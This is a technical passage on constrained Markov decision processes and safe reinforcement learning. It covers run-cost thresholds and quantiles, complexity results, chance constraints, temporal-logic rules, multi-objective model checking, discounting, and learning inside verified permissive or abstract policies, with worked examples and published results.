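An example in *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) shows why the policy needs the counter. The budget is 5, and the first step costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a safe action that costs 3 and a gamble that costs 1 or 6 with equal probability. If the first step costs 1, the safe action brings the total to 4, which is within budget. If it costs 3, the safe action brings the total to 6, which is over budget, but the gamble stays within budget half the time.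 An agent that knows the cost so far can therefore stay within budget with probability 3/4. An agent that ignores it succeeds with probability 1/2, whether it always plays safe, always gambles or chooses at random.

The best policy here gambles after an expensive first step. Its average cost is 5.25, compared with 5 for always playing safe, but it overspends only half as often. Haase and Kiefer make the same point with a commuter who does not want to be late, for whom walking may be better even if the bus is faster on average.

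### The smallest budget that is enough

Users often know how reliable the system should be but not what budget is realistic. A cost quantile is the smallest budget B for which some policy has at least a given probability τ of staying within it. In the gamble example, the highest probability of staying within budget changes with B as follows.

| Budget | Best probability of keeping to it |
|---|---|
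| 2 or 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 or 5 | 0.75 |
| 6 or more | 1 |

The quantile for τ = 0.75 is therefore 4, and raising the budget to 5 does not increase the probability of staying within it. For τ = 0.9 the quantile is 6, a budget the agent can be certain of staying within. A table like this can be more useful to a designer than a yes or no for one budget, because it shows where a little more money or fuel makes a large difference.

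To find a quantile, the tool can search by halving. It tests a budget in the middle of the range, and the answer shows which half to search next. Haase and Kiefer give a formula for a budget that is certainly large enough, provided that every policy reaches the goal with probability 1:

B = k · ⌈ n · (−ln(1 − τ) / pⁿ + 1) ⌉

Here n is the number of states, k is the largest cost of a step and p is the smallest nonzero probability in the model. With 10 states, k = 1, p = 0.1 and τ = 0.99, the formula gives about 460 billion. A binary search over that range takes only 39 tests, but a counter that runs into the billions is infeasible. In practice it is better to start with a small budget and double it until it is enough. The tool can also work upwards from a remaining budget of 0, since the result for each budget depends only on results for the same or smaller budgets.

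### How hard run-cost thresholds are

A checker can handle a reachability threshold or an expected-cost limit in time polynomial in the size of the model. With a run-cost threshold, the difficulty also depends on how large the numbers are. A budget of 1,000,000 has only seven digits, but the counter needs a million and one values, and each further digit multiplies that number by about ten. Haase and Kiefer asked whether a better method could avoid this growth. Their results concern deciding whether the cost can satisfy a given condition with probability at least τ, when the input gives costs and budgets as strings of digits.

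| Model | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Fixed policy, no loops | PP-complete |
| Fixed policy, loops allowed | In PSPACE, and at least as hard as PP |
| Choice of actions, no loops | PSPACE-complete |
| Choice of actions, loops allowed | EXP-complete |

PP is a class of counting-like problems that contains NP, so even checking a finished policy is hard in the worst case. Fifty steps with a random cost at each can produce 2⁵⁰ different totals, and the checker must determine how many are within the budget. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory, possibly over a very long time. EXP-complete problems provably need exponential time in the worst case.

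The EXP result covers conditions that combine several inequalities, such as a total cost of exactly 500. For a single upper budget, Haase and Kiefer proved PSPACE-hardness and left open whether the problem is as hard as EXP. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) settled a closely related question in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, where every step costs 1. They proved that deciding whether a given first action is best for reaching a target within H steps is EXP-complete when H is written in digits. But deciding whether the agent can be certain of reaching the target within H steps takes only polynomial time.

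These results concern worst cases with huge numbers. Checking a budget of 100 is still feasible, because many runs share the same total and the counter stays short. The unit of cost is an important modelling choice, however, since a budget of 100 euros gives 101 counter values and the same budget in cents gives 10,001. Rounding each step's cost up to the next euro keeps the counter short and is safe, because the true total can never exceed the counted one, but it may rule out policies that would have stayed within budget.

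### Approximate answers

Adding a reward to maximise makes the problem harder. The knapsack problem, in which someone packs the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit B, is a special case. The agent sees the items one by one and takes or leaves each, with value as its reward and weight as its cost. Finding the best load is NP-hard, even though there are no random outcomes and an empty bag always meets the limit.

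McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, studied budgets that the agent must respect at every moment. They proved that computing even a nontrivial approximation to the best policy is NP-hard in general. Their algorithm therefore lets the cost exceed the budget by up to a chosen ε, which allows it to find a policy with optimal reward in polynomial time if the costs are not too large. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an algorithm that computes a near-optimal deterministic policy under a single limit. That limit can be a budget that must hold with certainty or a limit on expected cost, but not a run-cost threshold.

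*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm with a guarantee for these thresholds, which that literature calls chance constraints. For runs of fixed length, the algorithm either reports correctly that no policy meets the limits or returns a policy that earns at least the best reward possible within them. The returned policy may break the limits slightly, but its cost exceeds B + ε with probability at most λ + ε. With λ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, up to 6 per cent of runs may overspend by more than 0.01.

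A user who cannot accept any violation can run the algorithm with B − ε and λ − ε. The policy it returns meets the original limits but may earn less reward than the best safe policy. The algorithm may also find no solution to this stricter problem even when the original problem has one.

The method runs in polynomial time but can still be slow. For one constraint, S states, A actions and runs of H steps, the bound on its running time grows with H⁷·S⁶·A/ε³. With 100 states, 10 steps, costs between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, this is about 10²²·A operations. For a run-cost threshold, S must also include the cost counter. A very small λ requires an even smaller ε, and reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies the bound by at least a million. McMahan tested the method only on knapsack problems, where it almost always stayed within the budget and ran faster than a textbook approximation algorithm.

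The algorithm can combine different kinds of constraint, such as limits on average energy use and on the probability of overspending, but the number of constraints must be fixed. If that number grows with the size of the problem, finding a policy that even approximately meets them is NP-hard again.

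## What each formulation can and cannot state

A limit on average cost and a limit on the probability of a high-cost run lead to different policies even in the three-route example. Suppose the user counts any run with a cost of 5 or more as a failure. Only runs on route B can fail, and one in ten does.

| Constraint | Best policy | Expected reward | Expected cost | P(cost ≥ 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
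| P(cost ≥ 5) ≤ 0.05 | C | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Expected cost ≤ 1 | B | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Both | A or B, with probability 1/2 each | 1.5 | 1 | 0.05 |

With only the threshold, the robot takes C, the route with the highest average cost, because C always costs 4 and so never counts as a failure. With only the budget, it takes B, which fails twice as often as the threshold allows. With both, the budget excludes C and the threshold limits B to half of the runs, so the robot chooses between A and B at random with equal probability.

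A budget for the average does give some protection against expensive runs. If costs are never negative, runs that cost b or more contribute at least b·P(cost ≥ b) to the average, which gives Markov's inequality:

P(cost ≥ b) ≤ E[cost] / b

An expected cost of 1 therefore guarantees only that P(cost ≥ 5) ≤ 0.2. No better general bound exists, since a route that costs 5 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise reaches it exactly. To lower the bound to 0.05, the user would have to set an expected-cost budget of 0.25. Every route costs at least 1 on average, so that budget rules out all of them, including A and C, which never fail.

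The threshold is also a poor substitute for the budget, because it does not limit how far a cost can exceed it. Route B's failure probability would still be 0.1 if its bad outcome cost 10,000 instead of 10. Even if costs are whole numbers no greater than 10, P(cost ≥ 5) ≤ 0.05 only guarantees an average of at most 0.95·4 + 0.05·10 = 4.3. A threshold suits a harm that occurs at a definite point, such as a battery running out, while an average suits a cost that adds up over many runs, such as an electricity bill.

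### Turning thresholds into expected costs

Both limits still fit into a CMDP, because a probability is the average of a quantity that is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't. We can give the robot a second cost, equal to 1 if the run costs 5 or more. Its expected value is 0.1·x_B, so the threshold becomes the linear constraint 0.1·x_B ≤ 0.05. Adding this constraint to the linear program for the three routes gives the coin toss between A and B.

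Any reachability threshold can be written as a cost constraint, as in the cart-pole example. If a run incurs a cost of 1 when it first enters a bad state and no other costs, and there is no discounting, then P≤λ(reach bad) and C(π) ≤ λ are the same constraint. *Robust optimal policies for Markov decision processes with safety-threshold constraints* (Dimitrova, Fu and Topcu, 2016) treats safety thresholds as a special case of limits on expected total cost.

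To make the expected cost equal the probability of failure, a constrained Markov decision process must assign a cost of 1 to the first failure in a run and no cost to later ones. If a robot hits a wall twice in 10 per cent of its runs and never in the others, assigning a cost of 1 to every collision gives an expected cost of 0.2, while the probability of a collision is 0.1. The modeller can avoid counting repeat failures by ending the run at the first one or by adding to the state a flag that records whether the run has already failed.

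A run-cost threshold also requires the modeller to add the cost counter. Going over budget is then treated like entering any other bad state and incurs the charge of 1.

An expected-cost constraint can also be translated into a probability constraint if no run can cost more than some maximum M. If the robot enters a bad state with probability cost/M at the end of each run, an expected cost of at most κ becomes a failure probability of at most κ/M. With M = 10, the budget of 1 for the three routes becomes a threshold of 0.1. Routes A and B reach the bad state with probability 0.1, and C with probability 0.4. There is little practical reason to do this, since model checkers handle expected costs directly.

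### A rule about the order of events

Some safety rules concern the order of events. A hospital might require a robot that has visited the isolation ward to go to the disinfection station before it enters the kitchen. Whether entering the kitchen breaks this rule depends on where the robot has been, which cannot be determined from its current location alone.

Engineers write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". A tool turns the formula into an automaton, a small machine that follows the run and stores only the information needed to check the rule. Here the automaton has three modes and starts in "clean".

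| Mode | Event | Next mode |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Robot visits the isolation ward | Contaminated |
| Contaminated | Robot visits the disinfection station | Clean |
| Contaminated | Robot enters the kitchen | Violated |

All other events leave the mode unchanged. The product of the MDP and the automaton has a state for each pair of a location and a mode. Breaking the rule means reaching a state whose mode is "violated", so the rule becomes a threshold on the probability of reaching such a state, which can be written as an expected cost.

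Suppose 30 per cent of runs begin with a call to the isolation ward. In every run, the robot then has to get from the corridor to the kitchen. It earns a reward of 5 if it goes straight there and 3 if it stops at the disinfection station on the way. The hospital accepts a violation probability of 0.03.

A policy that sees only the location must go straight with the same probability p in every run. It breaks the rule with probability 0.3p, so keeping that probability to at most 0.03 limits p to 0.1, and the expected reward is 3 + 2·0.1 = 3.2. In the product, "corridor, clean" and "corridor, contaminated" are separate states, so the robot can always go straight from the clean state and go straight with probability 0.1 from the contaminated one. The violation probability is still 0.03, but the expected reward rises to 0.7·5 + 0.3·3.2 = 4.46.

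This construction makes the model larger, with up to three times as many states in this example. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues rely on the same construction when they develop their method only for avoiding bad states. The construction covers every LTL rule that a run can break at a definite step. No single step breaks a rule such as "keep returning to the charger forever", but verification researchers can reduce rules of that kind to reachability as well.

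### Multi-objective model checking

Verification researchers also arrived at the CMDP's linear program. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) shows how to decide whether a single policy can meet several probability bounds at once. The method reduces temporal rules to reachability, then solves essentially the same linear program over occupancy measures, with γ = 1. The program can handle these bounds because the probability of reaching a target is the expected number of first arrivals there.

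In one published example, an agent chooses among three actions. The first reaches target 1 with probability 0.6, the second reaches target 2 with probability 0.8, and the third reaches each target with probability 0.5. Suppose the user requires target 2 with probability at least 0.6 and wants the best chance of target 1. The agent should choose the third action with probability 2/3 and the second otherwise, which gives a probability of 1/3 for target 1. This problem is a CMDP described in different terms.

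Without a discount, an agent that can loop forever may make an infinite expected number of visits to a state, and the linear program then has no matching solution. Etessami and colleagues therefore remove the states from which the agent cannot reach any target. They prove that a memoryless policy is then enough if reaching a target ends the run, though it may have to randomise. For general temporal rules, the policy may also need memory. The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP but doubly exponential in the length of the LTL formulas.

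In *Quantitative Multi-Objective Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (2011), Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues extended the approach to expected costs and rewards and built a tool for it. A user can set both a collision threshold and an energy budget, then optimise a third quantity within those limits. The *Multi-objective properties* page of the PRISM manual includes a query for the lowest expected time with an expected energy use of at most 1.45, which is an ordinary CMDP problem.

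Linear programs become slow on large models, and Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, replaced them with repeated value iteration. To put every objective in the same form, they turn each probability into a reward of 1 for first reaching the target. The state has to record which targets the run has already reached, so n targets can multiply the number of states by up to 2ⁿ. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

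1. Choose a weight for each objective.
2. Find a policy that maximises the weighted sum, and record what it achieves on each objective separately.
3. Check whether a mixture of the recorded policies meets all the bounds. If not, use the gap to choose new weights, unless the last result proves that no policy can meet the bounds.

The ratio of two weights acts as a Lagrange multiplier. In the three-route problem with κ = 2, any choice of weights selects a single route or leaves a tie, which is why the Lagrangian learner cycled between B and C. The algorithm from Forejt and colleagues avoids the cycle because it keeps the results for both routes and can mix the two, taking C one time in three.

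On the benchmarks tested, this method was up to 150 times faster than linear programming and could handle models more than ten times as large. The number of rounds can be exponential in the worst case but was usually small. The published algorithm stops value iteration when the values change by less than a tolerance, so its results can be wrong, as with plain value iteration.

Because the mathematics is so similar, the formulations differ in practice mostly in what the user knows. Junges and colleagues note that multi-objective model checking would solve their robot's problem if the movement costs were known in advance. A learner without a model can use the same translation and assign a cost of 1 to each failure, but it has to estimate the failure probability from runs. If the true probability is 0.001, it needs about 100,000 runs to reduce the standard error to a tenth of that value. A model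 checker computes the probability from the transition table, however rare the failure is.

### What discounting changes

The translations hold only without a discount, but many CMDP algorithms discount their costs. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 200 counts as 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134, so a policy that is certain to fail at step 200 satisfies a discounted budget of 0.15. An optimiser can meet such a budget by delaying the failure instead of preventing it.

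The discounted cost can underestimate the failure probability but never overestimate it, because no weight exceeds 1. A discounted budget of λ therefore accepts every policy that meets P≤λ(reach bad), along with some that don't.

We can still get a guarantee over a limited time. Every failure in the first H steps counts for at least γᴴ, so

P(failure within H steps) ≤ discounted cost / γᴴ

The user has to set a discounted budget of 0.00134 to guarantee a failure probability of at most 0.01 over 200 steps. Like the budget derived from Markov's inequality, this budget guarantees the requirement but rules out some policies that meet it. For example, a policy whose only risk is a 1 per cent chance of failing at the first step meets the requirement, but its discounted cost of about 0.01 exceeds the budget. The budget also gives no useful bound on the failure probability long after step 200.

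The discounted cost is exactly the right quantity in one case, when every step has a 1 per cent chance of being the last for reasons unrelated to safety. A run is then still going at step t with probability 0.99ᵗ, and lasts 100 steps on average. The discounted cost is the probability that the robot fails before the run ends. This may describe a game that players leave at random, but it doesn't describe a robot that works until somebody switches it off. Savas, Verginis and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* that a discounted total cannot express a reachability requirement without restrictive assumptions about the MDP.

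### Why unequal discounts can require memory

Many users want to discount the reward but not the failures. This combination can make memoryless policies much worse than policies with memory.

Suppose a machine can work fast or slowly at each step. Working fast earns a reward of 3 but breaks the machine with probability 0.1, which ends the run. Working slowly earns 1 and carries no risk. The reward has a discount factor of 0.9, and the probability that the machine ever breaks must be at most 0.1.

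A memoryless policy has to work fast with the same probability at every step. If that probability is above zero, the machine eventually breaks with probability 1, so the only memoryless policy that meets the threshold always works slowly. It earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10. A policy with memory can work fast once and slowly after that. It breaks the machine with probability 0.1 and earns 3 + 0.9·0.9·10 = 11.1.

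With equal discounts, the machine's policy would not need memory. The policy that works fast once has a discounted total of 1 fast step and 8.1 slow ones. Dividing the fast steps by the total gives a memoryless policy that works fast with probability 1/9.1, or about 0.11. It has the same reward as the first policy, 11.1, and the same discounted failure cost, 0.1, but it is certain to break the machine eventually. A memoryless policy can reproduce the discounted number of fast steps, which determines the reward, or the undiscounted number, which determines the risk, but here it cannot reproduce both.

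If the constraint requires the agent to reach a goal, an optimal policy may not exist. In an example from Savas and colleagues, an agent must reach the goal with probability 1, and at each step it can wait at no cost or move to the goal at a cost of 1. If it moves with probability δ at each step and the discount factor is 0.9, its expected discounted cost is δ / (1 − 0.9·(1 − δ)). This is about 0.53 for δ = 0.1, 0.09 for δ = 0.01 and 0.01 for δ = 0.001. The agent can always lower the cost by choosing a smaller δ, but if δ = 0, it never reaches the goal.

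A limit on failure does not have this gap, because an agent that keeps postponing a failure approaches a policy that never fails, and that policy also satisfies the limit.

### Bounds that must hold in every reachable state

All the constraints so far apply to the average over runs from the initial state. The coin toss between A and B meets the 0.05 threshold before the coin lands, but once the robot is on route B, its failure probability is 0.1. If the user wants the threshold to hold at every point of every run, the robot can't take B. The budget of 1 still applies, so the robot has to take A and earns 1 instead of 1.5.

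Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study this stronger requirement for discounted costs. They set a bound for each state, and whenever a run reaches that state, the expected cost from then on must stay within the bound. One of their motivating cases is a robot that enters a narrow passage near people, where a low average risk at departure does not guarantee a low risk once the robot is in the passage.

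Their small example shows why a single budget cannot replace these bounds. A run starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, then moves to s₃, where the agent can do nothing or take an action that earns 1 and costs 1. The bound is 0 at s₁ and 1 at s₂ and s₃. Because runs from s₁ also reach s₃, a memoryless policy must never take the action and therefore earns nothing. A policy that remembers the start can take the action only after s₂, and it earns γ/2 on average. The occupancy measure adds up the visits to s₃ from both starts, so it does not record which start each visit came from.

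Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard. Their algorithm finds a near-optimal policy with memory in polynomial time, though that policy may exceed each bound by a small chosen amount. Policies with memory are easier to search, even though there are more of them, because the policy can store a target for the remaining reward and cost instead of the whole history. It updates this target after each step.

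A threshold at the initial state still limits how often runs reach states where failure is likely. If at most 1 per cent of runs fail, then at most 2 per cent can reach a state from which failure is at least 50 per cent likely, because at least half of those runs go on to fail. When λ = 0, a threshold at the initial state is equivalent to one at every reachable state, because a run that cannot fail from the start cannot fail from any state it reaches.

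### Nested probabilities

PCTL allows one probability bound inside another. For example, a rule might require that at most 5 per cent of runs reach a state from which the probability of failure exceeds 0.42. This is easy to check for a fixed policy. The tool computes the failure probability of every state, marks those above 0.42 and then computes the probability of reaching a marked state.

Finding a policy that satisfies the rule is harder, because the marked states depend on the policy. Suppose a building has two of the doorways from the earlier example, where a robot that always waits fails with probability 0.5 and a robot that takes the detour fails with probability 0.4. The robot comes to the first doorway in 5 per cent of runs and to the second in another 5 per cent. It may wait at either doorway and take the detour at the other, since only the doorway where it waits is then marked.

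Averaging the occupancy measures of these two policies gives a memoryless policy that fails with probability 0.45 at each doorway, so both doorways are marked and 10 per cent of runs reach a marked state. The average of two permitted policies is therefore forbidden. This cannot happen with expected-cost budgets, because if two occupancy measures satisfy a linear inequality, so does their average. Adding more budgets on the same states would therefore not reproduce this constraint.

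### Worst cases over uncertain models

An engineer who estimates transition probabilities from data may know only a range for each, and may want the threshold to hold for every model within those ranges. The same policy then has a different occupancy measure in each model, so a single linear constraint is no longer enough to express the requirement.

Dimitrova and colleagues replace the threshold constraint with a stricter one that is easier to compute. They assign each action the highest probability, over all the models, that it leads directly to a bad state. They then require the sum of these probabilities to stay below the threshold on every possible run. The sum is never lower than the true failure probability of a memoryless policy, because it ignores the chance that the run ends before the later risks arise.

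The substitute can reject policies that meet the true threshold. In one of the paper's examples, a fast route has two steps, each with a worst-case failure probability of 0.3. The route's true worst-case failure probability is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, which is below the threshold of 0.55, but the charges add up to 0.6. The method therefore selects a slower route with three steps at 0.15 each. A loop can make this worse because the total charge has no upper limit if a run can repeat a risky step any number of times.

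The substitute also removes the benefit of randomising. In another example, where the probabilities are known, a safe policy earns 0.3 and a risky one earns 0.9025 with a failure probability of 0.0975. With a threshold of 0.05, the robot could choose between them with a fair coin toss, which would earn 0.60125 on average with a failure probability of 0.04875. The substitute forbids this because a run that follows the risky policy can collect charges of 0.1.

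A budget that no run may exceed is easier to enforce. If all the models in the range allow the same transitions and differ only in their probabilities, the highest cost a run can reach is the same in each. Dimitrova and colleagues add a cost counter and remove every action that could lead to a run exceeding the budget, whatever the exact probabilities. They then choose the remaining policy with the best worst-case reward.

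## Verifying a set of policies first and learning inside it

Solving a CMDP by linear programming requires every cost in advance, but the robot in the janitor problem from Junges and colleagues has only a lower and an upper bound on the fuel cost of each action. It can determine which policies are safe, but not which of them has the lowest cost. A solver therefore computes a set of safe policies first, and Q-learning then searches that set for the lowest-cost policy.

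### Permissive policies

A permissive policy lists the allowed actions for each state. An ordinary policy complies with it if it picks only listed actions. The permissive policy is safe if every complying policy meets the threshold P≤λ(reach bad). The requirement is this strict because a learner tries allowed actions in combinations that nobody can predict.

Allowing every action that any safe policy uses does not guarantee safety, as Junges and colleagues show with a small example. The threshold is 0.3, and the agent chooses between a and b in the first state and between c and d in the second, which gives four deterministic policies.

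| First state | Second state | Meets the threshold of 0.3? |
|---|---|---|
| a | c | No, it fails with probability 0.36 |
| a | d | Yes |
| b | c | Yes |
| b | d | Yes |

The three safe policies together use all four actions, so allowing all four also allows the unsafe combination of a and c. A safe list has to forbid either a or c, and forbidding either one also rules out one safe policy. An agent with memory could avoid this problem by not taking c after a, but Junges and colleagues consider only memoryless policies, for practical reasons.

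The solver could instead store the forbidden combinations themselves, but there may be far too many. Suppose a run passes through n stages and reaches the bad state if it gets through all of them. At each stage, a cautious action diverts the run to safety with probability 1/2, while a reckless action never does. If the probability of reaching the bad state must not exceed 0.5^(n/2 + 1), the agent can take at most n/2 − 1 reckless actions, and any n/2 of them exceed the limit. With 4 stages there are 6 forbidden pairs. With 20 stages there are 184,756 forbidden sets of ten actions, and with 40 stages about 138 billion sets of twenty. The number of such minimal conflicts can thus grow exponentially with the number of states, and Junges and colleagues conclude that an exact description of all safe policies is probably not feasible.

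### Computing a safe list of actions

They settle for one safe list at a time and compute it with an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a mixture of logical and arithmetic conditions. For each state s and action a, the solver chooses a yes-or-no value y(s, a), which determines whether the list allows the action. It also chooses a number p(s) between 0 and 1 for each state. These values must meet four conditions:

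1. p(s₀) ≤ λ.
2. Every state has at least one allowed action.
3. p(s) = 1 in every bad state.
4. If the list allows a in s, then p(s) ≥ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a)·p(s′).

The fourth condition makes p(s) at least as high as the risk of every allowed action. So p(s) is an upper bound on the failure probability of any policy that takes only allowed actions, for the same reason that the check in optimistic value iteration proves an upper bound. The bound also covers policies that randomise or change during a run, so the learner can explore freely among the allowed actions.

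However, the threshold applies to each run separately, so with λ = 0.1, a learner that needs 1,000 training runs may fail in 100 of them on average without violating the specification.

A list with one action per state can satisfy all four conditions, but it leaves the learner nothing to choose. Mixed-integer linear programming, which optimises a linear function when some variables must be whole numbers, can find the list with the most allowed actions. Junges and colleagues preferred an SMT solver because it can accept new conditions without starting again. Their prototype adds actions to the list until adding another would be unsafe.

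The number of allowed actions turned out to be a poor measure of the learner's freedom. A solver can often increase it by making much of the model unreachable and then allowing every action there, but the learner can never use those actions. Junges and colleagues suggest counting only actions in reachable states, but the solver became drastically slower when they tried to guide it towards this.

### The learning loop

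At the start, the algorithm sets each unknown cost to its lower bound. It then repeats these steps:

1. The solver computes a safe permissive policy that excludes the policies already found.
2. Q-learning explores within it and finds the cheapest complying policy. The learner starts with overly optimistic estimates, which encourage it to try new actions, and it records the true costs as it meets them.
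3. A planner computes the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal in the whole model, ignoring safety and using lower bounds for any costs still unknown. No safe policy can cost less than this.
4. The loop stops if the learned policy meets the cost target κ or if its cost equals the lower bound from step 3, which proves it optimal. Otherwise, the algorithm excludes the policy by requiring the next list to forbid at least one of its actions.

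In the example with four policies, suppose the lowest-cost safe policy is a with d, but the first list forbids a. Q-learning can then find only b with c or b with d. If it returns b with c, the next list must forbid b or c. If that list forbids c, it allows a with d, so the second round finds the best policy.

When the solver finds no further list, the best policy so far has the lowest cost of any safe deterministic policy. In the worst case, the loop must go through every safe policy first. A randomised policy may have an even lower cost. Junges and colleagues outline an extension that allows a fixed number of action distributions in each state, but this produces nonlinear conditions that the mixed-integer method cannot handle.

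They tested the loop on three kinds of model. The first was the janitor grid. In the second, a machine such as a saw follows a line, and higher speeds make it more likely to drift too far off. In the third, an explorer crosses a grid and must send messages successfully over unreliable channels before it has moved too far without contact. The times below are cumulative and cover only computing the lists. They are presumably in seconds, though the published table gives no unit.

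| Model | States | λ | Best safe cost | Round | Time | Lower bound | Best cost found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janitor, 5 × 5 | 625 | 0.1 | 88.6 | 1 | 813 | 84 | 88.6 |
| Line, smaller | 455 | 0.01 | 716.0 | 1 | 41 | 715.4 | 717.1 |
| | | | | 13 | 306 | 715.9 | 716.5 |
| Line, larger | 625 | 0.12 | 966.0 | 1 | 304 | 964.8 | 968.2 |
| | | | | 8 | 738 | 965.6 | 966.7 |
| Explorer, smaller | 823 | 0.08 | 54.5 | 1 | 5 | 0.3 | 113.3 |
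| | | | | 3 | 105 | 0.3 | 57.3 |
| Explorer, larger | 1,495 | 0.12 | 72.9 | 1 | 15 | 0.42 | 163.1 |
| | | | | 7 | 1,319 | 0.42 | 78.2 |

On the janitor grid, the first list already contained the best policy, but the loop could not prove it because the lower bound stayed at 84. On the line models, the loop also got within 1 per cent of the optimal cost in the first round. On the explorer models, the first policies had more than twice the optimal cost, and after seven rounds the result for the larger model was still 7 per cent above the optimum. The lower bound was useless there because the lowest-cost way to reach the goal is never to communicate, which is unsafe. Junges and colleagues note that multi-objective model checking would give a much better bound because it would account for the safety threshold.

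All of these models are tiny, yet the solver took a long time. With this method, learning can be safe from the first step if the transition probabilities are correct, but these results give little reason to expect the method to work on models with millions of states.

### Abstract policies

One way to handle larger problems is to verify a much coarser model. In *Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies* (Mason, Calinescu and colleagues, 2017), the designer builds an abstract MDP by hand, keeping only what matters for the constraints and objectives. In the first case study, a robot collects six flags in a building with security cameras at four doorways, and its mission ends if a camera detects it. The full model has 14,976 states, one for each combination of position and flags collected. The abstract model has 448 states because it treats each room or hall as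 a single place, and its actions are moves between rooms.

An abstract policy picks one such move in every abstract state, and PRISM can check the resulting Markov chain quickly. The procedure generates many candidate policies, discards those that break a constraint and keeps the Pareto front. A policy is on the front if no other candidate is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The user picks a policy from the front, and the agent may not take any action that contradicts it during learning. For instance, if the chosen policy never enters Room A, the agent cannot step north from the square below the room's door. The agent still has to learn where the flags are and how best to cross each doorway.

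The robot's owners required it to reach the goal with probability at least 0.75 and to collect more than two flags. Mason and colleagues wrote the second requirement as an expected reward above 2. This is weaker than the original requirement because it constrains only the average reward, which also includes 1 for reaching the goal.

The abstract model allows about 4 × 10⁹⁹ policies. Mason and colleagues drew 10,000 at random and found that 14 met both constraints. They trained agents under three of these, then ran each final policy 10,000 times.

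| Abstract policy | Probability of reaching the goal | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary Q-learning) | 0.72 | 4.01 |
| A | 0.90 | 2.85 |
| B | 0.81 | 3.62 |
| C | 0.78 | 4.50 |

The three constrained agents' results matched the values PRISM had computed for their abstract policies. Policy C beat unconstrained Q-learning on both measures, so Q-learning had not found the optimum even after 20 million episodes. The constrained agents needed only 100,000 episodes because the abstract policy had already solved the hard part of the navigation.

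The second case study was a simulated system that helps a person with dementia wash their hands. It can give voice prompts, and it calls a caregiver after too many mistakes. The designers wanted the caregiver to come at least once every four days but no more than once a day. At five washes a day, the probability of a call must be between 0.05 and 0.2 per wash. Here an abstract policy sets, for each stage of the task, how many mistakes the person must have made before the system gives a prompt. Of 10,000 random policies, 786 met the constraints.

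| Abstract policy | Probability of calling the caregiver | Distress (expected number of prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary Q-learning) | 0.0004 | 8.31 |
| A | 0.08 | 2.17 |
| B | 0.13 | 1.70 |
| C | 0.18 | 1.38 |

In this case, the constrained agents took 100 million episodes to learn, compared with 1 million for the ordinary learner, because they gave fewer prompts and so had fewer chances to learn which voice the person preferred.

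Ordinary Q-learning is a weak comparison because it has no information about the constraints. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Formally Verified Abstract Policies* (Mason, 2018) therefore added two other learners. One, which assumes the worst possible outcome, went straight to the goal without collecting any flags, and in the hand-washing task it called the caregiver immediately every time. The other, a risk-sensitive learner that gives more weight to bad surprises, could meet the constraints in both tasks, but only after its risk setting was tuned by trial and error. With that tuning, its distress scores in the hand-washing task were between 7 and 8.

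Neither case study includes a CMDP learner, the obvious baseline. Mason and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no existing safe learning method supported their kinds of constraint. PCTL can express more than cost budgets can, but all the constraints in the two case studies are bounds on reachability probabilities or expected rewards, which a CMDP can also express.

The random search also looks unnecessary for the flag model. With 448 states and at most four moves in each, the linear program from multi-objective model checking would have at most 1,792 unknowns. Solving it could give the exact trade-off between reaching the goal and collecting flags, including for randomised policies, which the search excludes.

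### When the abstraction is wrong

The abstract model describes an agent that has finished learning. The camera at the door of Room A detects the robot with probability 0.18 in full view, 0.12 in partial view and 0.06 at the hidden edge. The abstract model uses 0.06, on the assumption that the agent will learn to keep to the edge. A trained robot that enters and leaves Room A therefore escapes detection with probability 0.94² ≈ 0.88. If the robot crosses in full view both times while it is still learning, the probability is 0.82² ≈ 0.67, which is already below the required 0.75.

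This makes the guarantee weaker than the one from Junges and colleagues. Mason and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may break the requirements if the agent has not learned enough to find the optimum. Building the abstract model with 0.18 instead would also protect the robot during training, but the checker would then reject every policy that always visits Room A.

The probabilities and rewards in the abstract model may also be wrong, so Mason's thesis adds a repair loop. After training, the user tests the learned policy. If it breaks the requirements, the algorithm updates the model with the observed values, computes new abstract policies and trains the agent again. The agent reuses what it has learned where the old and new policies agree.

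Mason tested the loop with 30 deliberately altered models for each case study. The loop found a safe policy in 26 of the 30 flag-collection experiments, usually after one update but sometimes after two or three. In the other four, an extensive search found no safe abstract policy, and there may not have been one. All 30 hand-washing experiments succeeded after one update. The flag robot sometimes needed more updates because its abstract policy kept it out of some rooms, where it could not detect the model's errors.

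The loop repairs a model only after the agent has learned an unsafe policy, which may be too late on a real robot. It also cannot add states that the designer left out, and it does not detect an overly pessimistic model. If the cameras are weaker than the designer assumed, the learned policy passes its safety test, so the loop stops and better policies remain forbidden.

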